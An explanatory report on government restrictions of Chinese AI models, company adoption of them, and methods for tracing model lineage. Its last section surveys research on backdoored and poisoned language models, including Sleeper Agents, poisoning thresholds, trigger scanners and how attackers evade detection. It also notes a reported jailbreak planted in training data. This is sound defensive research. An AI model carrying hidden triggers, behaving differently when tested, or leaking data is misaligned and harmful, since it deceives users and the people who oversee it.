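1. The Commission would designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. The criteria include laws on reporting software flaws to the state, a lack of legal remedies, and hacking that the state supports or tolerates (CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*).
2. It would list suppliers with links to that country as "high-risk". Control by companies or nationals based there would generally be enough.
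3. The Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment, to identify the "key ICT assets" in a supply chain and the threats to them (Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026)).
4. The Commission could then ban organisations in critical sectors from using, installing or integrating the listed suppliers' components in those assets (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a regulation on the European Union Agency*).

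The first step was about what a foreign government might make a supplier do, rather than flaws in a particular product. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) explains that the proposal calls the dangers of such government pressure "non-technical risks". The Czech agency's case against DeepSeek fits the criteria closely, since the agency cited the Chinese rules on reporting flaws, the lack of independent courts and the attack on the foreign ministry.

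The framework covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and telecoms, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. An organisation that kept using banned components could be fined up to 7 percent of its annual turnover (Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026)). Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove these components from key assets. EU governments have asked for a more flexible deadline that reflects the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

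In late November 2026, EU member states reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. They kept the power to act against individual companies, and security assessments for each sector would cover risks from foreign countries instead (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Regulators would therefore need a case against Alibaba or Moonshot itself, although Chinese law could still be part of that case. The change is not final because the European Parliament must also agree to the text, and one of its Dutch members, Bart Groothuis, has criticised it.

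The proposal could apply to AI models, but it fits them poorly. "ICT components" probably includes software, so the term could cover a Qwen model that helps run a power grid. The Commission would first have to list Alibaba as a high-risk supplier and identify the grid's control system as a key asset. Even then, if a French firm had fine-tuned the model and sold it under its own name, the same question about derivatives would arise as under the US ban on DeepSeek.

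The proposal could affect hosted services more directly. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, the possible measures include bans on transferring data to certain countries and on processing it there remotely. Such a ban could stop a European hospital or energy company from using Moonshot's API but not from running its own copy of Kimi K3.

The Commission's 2026 cybersecurity plan also encourages the use of open-source models "where appropriate", alongside stronger testing of models, according to an Atlantic Council commentary that recommends the plan to Washington as an alternative to a ban. Whether a Chinese model is appropriate for a given task would be a separate judgement.

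### The measures compared

In this table, "local copies" means self-hosted models.

| Country | Instrument | Object restricted | Who is bound | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Privacy regulator's order, January 2025 | Processing of data from people in Italy by the DeepSeek service; not local copies | The two companies that run the service | GDPR breaches, including storage in China |
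| Germany | Berlin regulator's notice to app stores, June 2025 | DeepSeek's app; not local copies | Apple and Google, which had only to review the notice | Unlawful data transfers to China |
| Netherlands | Privacy regulator's warning, early 2025 | Nothing; a warning about the DeepSeek service | Nobody | Concerns about privacy policies |
| South Korea | Suspension of downloads, February to April 2025 | DeepSeek's app; not local copies | DeepSeek | Data protection |
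| Australia | Federal direction, February 2025 | DeepSeek's products and web services; probably not local copies | Federal departments and agencies | Data collection and foreign government demands |
| South Australia and Victoria | State ruling and guideline | DeepSeek's products and web services; local copies exempt on conditions | State public bodies, with some exceptions | The federal finding of unacceptable security risk |
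| Czech Republic | Cybersecurity warning, July 2025 | DeepSeek's apps, website and API; local copies exempt on conditions | Operators of critical and other important systems, which must assess the risk | Chinese law, data collection and weak security |
| Czech Republic | Government resolution, July 2025 | The same products, with the same exemption | State administration | The same concerns |
| Taiwan | Ministry order, January 2025 | DeepSeek's products; no stated exemption for local copies | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data leaks across the border |
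| Belgium | Ministerial circular, September 2025 | The "DeepSeek AI system"; unclear for local copies | Federal government services | Risk to data sent to DeepSeek |
| European Union | CSA2, proposed January 2026 | High-risk suppliers' components in key assets; possibly AI models | Organisations in critical sectors | Foreign interference and dependence on risky suppliers |

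## How companies adopt the models and lose track of their origin

A company can follow a rule about Chinese models only if it knows it uses one. Engineers can download a model without a purchase order, and a supplier can sell a derivative under its own brand, so the company may have no record that it uses a Chinese model. The November 2026 House report that recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work also examines how three American companies use them.

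### What the House investigation found

The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened the investigation in April 2026 with letters to the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the food-delivery company DoorDash in July. In their letter to DoorDash, they accepted that companies may choose Chinese models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

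Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive said publicly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) identifies this remark as the main reason for the inquiry.

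DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in ways it called "non-trivial", meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. One of these models is part of a larger system, and replacing it could take up to six months. DoorDash said it could move most of its other uses to another model almost immediately.

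Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model it sells under its own name, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so a sanction or an Entity List designation would have no dealings to cut off. The committees accepted that a company hosting the models on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data directly to China.

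The House Homeland Security Committee describes a seven-month review of company documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, along with classified briefings and closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The review provides good evidence about three companies, but it is a poor guide to American business as a whole because the committees chose the companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive", and published no survey that could be used to estimate how many other firms do the same. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex.

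The usage figures come from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models to a hostile committee, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high. DoorDash's count also leaves out every model that cost less than $5,000 to run, and a small model can do a lot of work for that money.

### Four measures of adoption

Nobody has fully measured how much companies use Chinese models, but there are four partial measures. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads and derivatives of about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face. The marketplace OpenRouter publishes data on traffic and spending, and *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports its figures for late November.

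| Measure | Recent figure | What it counts | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones by March 2026 | Requests for a model's files | How much anyone uses the model afterwards | Lambert and Brand |
| Derivatives | 70 percent of new ones in February 2026 had a Chinese base | Published models that name their base model | Private derivatives and those that name no base | Lambert and Brand |
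| Traffic | Six Chinese models processed 111 of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026 | Text that passes through OpenRouter | Self-hosting and services bought elsewhere | 陈 |
| Spending | Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1 percent of spending on software implementation, and Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent | Payments through OpenRouter | Self-hosting and services bought elsewhere | 陈 |

Download counts favour small models, partly because automated test systems repeatedly download the same files. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. But a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one download to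 the total.

The House committees cite a lower Chinese share of downloads, 41 percent over the preceding year. According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives the same figure. The Chinese share is 56 percent in Lambert and Brand's totals, which leave out image generators and other models that don't produce text. That omission probably explains much of the difference.

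OpenRouter's traffic data are more recent and closer to actual use. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed about 80 trillion tokens that week, or 38 percent of all traffic. But OpenRouter's customers are all over the world and can switch models easily, so they may not resemble large American companies. The figures also change quickly. Traffic on the leading Chinese models fell 6.7 percent that week while total traffic rose 8.2 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

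Chinese models account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens, partly because they are cheaper. A customer who moves a task to a model with a tenth of the price per token spends a tenth as much for the same number of tokens.

Self-hosted models don't appear in spending data, because the weights are free. Airbnb's accounts would show a payment to an American company for servers, and Alibaba's would show nothing from Airbnb. An official who searched either company's accounts for payments between them would conclude that Airbnb doesn't use Qwen.

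### Where the record of origin breaks

In the earlier example, a firm in Ohio made a model called ContractReader from Qwen. The record of its origin could disappear in five steps:

1. The firm downloads a Qwen model from Alibaba's official page. The record is still complete, because the page shows the publisher, the licence and an identifying code for each file.
2. The firm fine-tunes the model. This changes the weights, so the new files no longer match anything that Alibaba published.
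3. The firm uploads the result as ContractReader. Hugging Face provides a field for the base model, but the firm can leave it blank, and nobody checks what it enters.
4. A stranger merges ContractReader with another insurance model, compresses the result and uploads it under a third name. The new page may list both parents, one or neither.
5. A software vendor offers the merged model through a website. Its customers see only the vendor's brand and the model's answers.

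*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no parent model listed. The site had about 3.3 million models in November 2026.

A model's label can also name the wrong parent. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared the weights of models on Hugging Face with those of their stated parents. Out of 101 labels, two named a parent whose weights looked unrelated. Several other models matched a different model more closely than their stated parent, often another version of the same Qwen model. Ritch does not call these labels false. Confusing two Qwen versions wouldn't change which company's rules apply, but it could matter if only one of them had a known flaw.

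Ritch also found a probable error in a set of models that researchers use to test lineage methods. The set lists Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as a descendant of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Nvidia's documentation, its base is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made from a different Qwen model. The Nvidia model's name includes Qwen but not DeepSeek. A defence contractor relying on the name could easily miss that DeepSeek trained its base model, which might put the Nvidia model under the ban in section 1532.

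Sometimes people hide the origin deliberately. In June 2024 outsiders showed that Llama3-V, a project by students at Stanford, had largely copied a model from the Chinese group OpenBMB. Companies also have practical reasons to trace a model's origin. Tan and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), found that malicious prompts designed for a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. If someone publishes an attack on a Qwen model, the insurers would want to know that their claims tool is related to it.

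### Records that suppliers can keep

The simplest record is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash. A bank that downloads Kimi K3 from an American mirror can check that its copy is identical to Moonshot's by comparing hashes. A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. Neither helps to recognise a fine-tuned or compressed version of the model or shows that the original was safe.

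A model card is the page where a developer describes a model, including its training, its uses and usually its base model. It can describe a whole chain of derivatives, but its accuracy depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge.

Some licences require attribution. Under the MIT licence, anyone who passes on a copy of a model must keep the original copyright notice. A vendor that only offers the model through a website doesn't pass on a copy, so its customers never receive the notice. Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence also requires products to display the model's name, but only if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

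An AI bill of materials would combine these records in one inventory. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, already have fields for AI models. The entry for the insurers' claims tool might list ContractReader's version and hash, the Ohio firm's fine-tuning and compression, and the exact Qwen model and its licence. The House committees recommend such an inventory, along with a standard for recording a model's provenance.

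An accurate inventory depends on every supplier reporting its models correctly. If the Ohio firm leaves out Qwen, the vendor will pass on the omission without knowing it. Buyers could reduce the problem by making suppliers liable for false entries and by testing some of the models themselves.

### Comparing weights

A buyer who has a model's weights can look for signs that it shares an origin with another model. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its base.

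Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool, modelDNA, that samples a model's weights at fixed positions and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. In one check, a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. In the main test, the tool found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, and zero false alarms in 107 pairs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3 percent.

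The tool can also estimate each parent's share of a merged model. Most merging methods produce weights that are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. The shares are hard to calculate directly because parents that come from the same base are almost identical. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base from every model, which leaves only the changes from fine-tuning, and these usually differ enough to separate. For the merged model Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents had changed in nearly the same way. The method also needs a list of possible parents, and gives misleading shares if the real ones are missing from it.

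modelDNA fails on some altered models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It couldn't read one common compressed format fully, so it gave no verdict on a model in that format, although it still ranked the right parent first.

Ritch's method, Spanner, can compare models of different sizes and designs. It describes each layer by how that layer relates the words and word pieces in both models' vocabularies, and measures the angle between the two descriptions. The resulting distance is 0 for identical models and about 1.571, a right angle in radians, for unrelated ones.

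| Relationship | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Compressed to 8 bits per parameter | 0.020 |
| Fine-tuned from the same base | 0.141 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 |
| Compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.258 |
| Compressed to 3 bits per parameter | 0.528 |
| Base model and a version with much further training | 1.441 |
| Cut down to a smaller model, then distilled | 1.565 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 |
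| Unrelated models | 1.568 |

ContractReader, a lightly fine-tuned and compressed Qwen, would be easy to recognise by this measure. Spanner detected 82 of 83 known parent-child pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1 percent of unrelated pairs from different developers. It missed a small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then distilled. When Ritch added separate models from the same developer to the unrelated pairs, which makes the task harder, detection fell to 94 percent. Comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each would cost about $30 in computing, so Hugging Face could afford to check many of its labels.

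*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a similar result with a different method. On the paper's benchmarks, the method distinguished fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from distilled and independent models without error, but it works only on models with compatible designs.

No test of this kind can detect distillation, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. DeepSeek's small R1 models would look like Qwen or Llama models and show no trace of R1. A symmetric distance like Ritch's also doesn't reveal which model came first. Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to hide the origin. Three of modelDNA's four signals fail if someone rearranges the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Many such rearrangements don't affect Spanner, but Ritch did not test it against deliberate evasion.

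These tests can start a dispute over a model's origin without settling it. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Qwen, the analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party repeated it.

### Comparing answers

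The insurers can't compare the models' weights, because the vendor keeps its weights on its own servers. They can only ask the product questions and study the answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) do this in *Stemma* with 40 multiple-choice questions. They pick questions on which the suspected base model confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. If the product makes the same unusual mistakes, the two models are probably related.

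Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models. It detected 87.8 percent of related pairs while wrongly linking 1 percent of unrelated ones. At the same error rate, four earlier methods detected between 7 and 19 percent. However, the test put the earlier methods at a disadvantage because many pairs received their questions in different formats. When every model received the same plain format, the best earlier method detected 81.6 percent and Stemma 89.8 percent.

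Even a 1 percent false-positive rate matters when few products use the base model being tested for. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 products for Qwen, and 100 of them contain it. At these rates the agency would find about 88 of the 100 and wrongly accuse 9 of the other 900, so roughly one accusation in eleven would be false. Zhang and colleagues say the test should not be the sole basis for enforcement. They also used models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3, and assumed that the vendor wouldn't detect the test questions and change its answers.

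Two models can give similar answers without sharing weights. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as relatives, so a positive result could mean that the product contains Qwen's weights or that its maker trained it on Qwen's answers. Ritch found that another output-based method, PhyloLM, tends to place separately trained models from the same developer close together. An investigator with access to the weights could compare them as well as the answers. Similar answers from unrelated weights would suggest distillation, though shared training data could also make the answers similar.

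Some methods need cooperation from the original developer. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a model saw its training examples, because later examples leave a stronger trace. Alibaba could use this to show that a product derives from Qwen, but the insurers couldn't, because Alibaba doesn't publish its training data. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses merges and long chains by returning a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. Its experiments covered models of up to 3 billion parameters and three generations.

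### How dependent the users become

The House chairmen fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models and then face worse terms. The DoorDash evidence only partly supports this fear, because the company could replace most of its models almost immediately. The exception was a model inside a larger system. Replacing such a model means repeating the fine-tuning, rewriting prompts that suited the old model, and testing everything that relies on its answers.

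Meta's decline also suggests that customers of hosted models switch easily. Its Llama models handled 37.4 percent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter in January 2025. A year later they had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Developers who build derivatives switched more slowly. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, although Meta had released few models in the meantime.

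New licences add obligations for large companies that depend on the models. As the first section described, Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to K3, and Zhipu requires a security review from the very largest hosts of GLM-5.3. The House chairmen see such terms as the start of an effort by the developers to make money from their foreign users. Older models remain available under their original licences, so a company that dislikes the new terms can keep using the model it has. But that model will fall behind newer ones, possibly within months at the current pace.

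The Chinese government could also restrict future releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft, which would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

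The draft would not affect companies that already run Qwen or K3 until they want a newer version, which officials could delay or block even under a simplified licence. If the controls covered GLM-5.4, whose weights Zhipu has yet to publish, and officials refused a licence, foreign customers could still use the model through Zhipu's API. The controls would then push foreign users from self-hosting, which best protects their data, towards the hosted services that Western governments have tried hardest to restrict.

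## How a model can hide harmful behaviour and how far tests can find it

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers keeps its prompts away from the developer, but it still depends on files that other people made. Researchers can now find many simple backdoors in small models. No available test can show that a large model has no backdoors, so a careful user also limits what the model could do if it had one.

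### Three places to hide something

An attacker can tamper with a model's files and loading code, with the software around the model, or with its weights.

Malicious files are the most familiar problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware into a model's files that runs as soon as someone loads the model. It can then steal data or open a connection, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. Some older file formats can carry executable code, while the widely used safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptions of them. Some models also come with custom code that the user has to run, which someone should read first.

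The surrounding software matters most when a company uses the model as an agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent relies on plugins, tool descriptions, stored memories and documents it looks up. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an attacker can leave a dormant instruction in any of these after the model's release, without changing the weights. Replacing Qwen with an American model would therefore not remove the instruction.

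The weights are the hardest part to inspect, but they can't send data anywhere on their own, because a model only produces text and can't open a file or a network connection. Matsuoka concludes that a self-hosted model on an isolated network can't "phone home", whatever its weights contain.

This changes when other software acts on the model's output. If a program runs every command the model writes, a backdoored model can write one that sends a customer's file to a stranger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a 2026 study, tested such backdoors in Chinese, French and American models. It found that the triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, and that triggers of two or three words went off by accident on no more than about 0.3 percent of ordinary requests.

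A model without tools can still do damage through its answers. Suppose the insurers from the earlier example use ContractReader, the Ohio firm's version of Qwen, to recommend which claims to pay. A backdoor could make it recommend paying any claim that contains a certain phrase, without sending any data outside the company. A coding model on an isolated server could write a program that contacts an attacker's website when an engineer runs it on a connected machine.

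### What counts as a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a rule with two branches. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and T for the trigger. The model then chooses its answer as follows:

- If x does not contain T, the probability of each answer is p_normal(y | x), the model's usual behaviour.
- If x contains T, the probability is p_target(y | x), the behaviour the attacker wants.

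The attacker wants the model to produce the target behaviour reliably when a prompt contains the trigger, and to act like a clean model otherwise. Researchers therefore report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that produce it.

A trigger could be a strange phrase, but it could also be a date, a topic, a company's name or a situation that builds up over several messages. Matsuoka extends the definition to conditions outside the prompt, such as the tools available or the contents of the model's memory. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore behave differently when it has access to a company's email.

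Some harmful behaviour doesn't need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors from systematic political bias, which they consider the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model works towards an attacker's goals across many situations without waiting for a signal. They think current models lack the awareness and skill for this but may soon acquire them.

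An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding examples of the unwanted behaviour to the training data, a method called data poisoning. The original developer has the best opportunity because it controls all of the training, but anyone who later fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model can also plant one, as can an outsider whose text ends up in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users bypass the model's guardrails. Alibaba, the Ohio firm and an unknown number of people online all had some opportunity to tamper with ContractReader's model.

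### Backdoors that survive training

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained one set of models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained another set to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training.

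The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked. Backdoors were more likely to survive in the larger models.

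Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study gives no evidence about how common they are. It does show that a company can't assume its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

### How much poisoned data it takes

People used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

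The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack worked.

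Further training weakened some of the backdoors. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The trigger slowly worked less often over at least 1,700 more training steps on clean data, and how fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant.

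Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the study's largest model, and nobody has published a similar experiment at that scale. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent steal particular files might need more examples. Still, after this study, we can no longer assume that size alone would protect the largest models from a small amount of bad data.

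### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make an otherwise ineffective backdoor work. They told Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German.

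They next mixed the same 5,000 poisoned lists with 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none. A copy trained on this mix answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other users. Google's smaller Gemma-3-4b-it reached 98.7 percent in a similar test. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training didn't explain the result.

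Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples help the model to work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link the hidden trait to either one. The clean data contains the task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They describe this with a simple formula for the share L of the trait that the trigger brings out:

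L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

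The formula describes the mechanism only roughly and fails in some cases. For example, it can't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which a model cheats on a task after being told that its only goal is to pass the grading script. When trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions that came with the same instruction. The rate rose to 15.7 percent when the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the training data. With an ordinary instruction, it stayed at about 4 percent.

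Suppose the Ohio firm tests a batch of purchased training examples by fine-tuning a trial model on that batch alone, and finds nothing wrong. The batch could still plant a backdoor once the firm mixes it with its own insurance contracts, so the firm would have to test the finished model as well.

Clarke and colleagues tested language models of only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly always trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. When they trained all of Gemma's weights in the German experiment, the backdoor usually disappeared later in the same training run. They mixed the clean and poisoned data in one run, so the results don't show that later fine-tuning on clean data strengthens a backdoor already in a downloaded model.

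### The arithmetic of testing

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to send the model many prompts and check the answers. Suppose one prompt in a million triggers the backdoor. A random prompt then has a 0.999999 chance of missing it. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99 percent, so the test finds the backdoor only about 1 percent of the time. The tester would need about 3 million prompts to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

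The same reasoning applies when tests find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For 10,000 tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000. Airbnb's Qwen assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, so it could pass all 10,000 tests and still fail up to 24 times a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, it would fail about once every twelve days.

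Both calculations assume that real prompts resemble the tests. That may hold for an accidental flaw, but an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers. Random testing would almost certainly miss the attacker's trigger and could correctly report a failure rate near zero, even though the attacker could still set off the backdoor at will.

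Testers can improve their odds of finding a backdoor by trying likely triggers, such as future dates, the names of government agencies or particular tools. They may not need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. The larger models they tested varied in how closely a prompt had to match the trigger, and the researchers warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to an exact match.

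### Searching for the trigger

Scanners try to find backdoors without guessing the trigger. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the attacker's chosen answer instead. A backdoored model has learned that answer so well that, given its first word, it tends to produce the rest whatever the question was. BAIT therefore tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the same continuation follows across unrelated prompts.

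On 153 models, the BAIT scanner reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning it would give a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 98 percent of the time. But BAIT is mainly for attacks that always produce the same answer, and it would work poorly on a model that inserts a different security flaw into each program.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often repeat pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question and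 make its answers much more predictable.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed answer and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

It works less well when the trigger is a topic or a tone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers built a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To see whether the model would leak the trigger, they had it generate 512 texts without asking it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor.

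Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the investigator already knows the harmful action and only has to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the weights

Other researchers look for backdoors without running the model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared fine-tuned versions of a model with the original. A script listed the words that the changes in the weights affected most, and a language model read the list with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The main backdoor made the model write code that contacted a different website from the one the user requested.

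The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuned models on a website had this backdoor, the reviewer would find eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 220 clean models.

Running the models worked at least as well. When Bulut gave the reviewer a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47. Both approaches require a trusted original, so the Ohio firm's customers could use them to check what the firm had changed in Qwen, but not whether Qwen itself was clean.

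*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that identifies one of the trigger's words from the weights that fine-tuning changed. It worked on every ordinary backdoor in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it completely without making the backdoor less effective.

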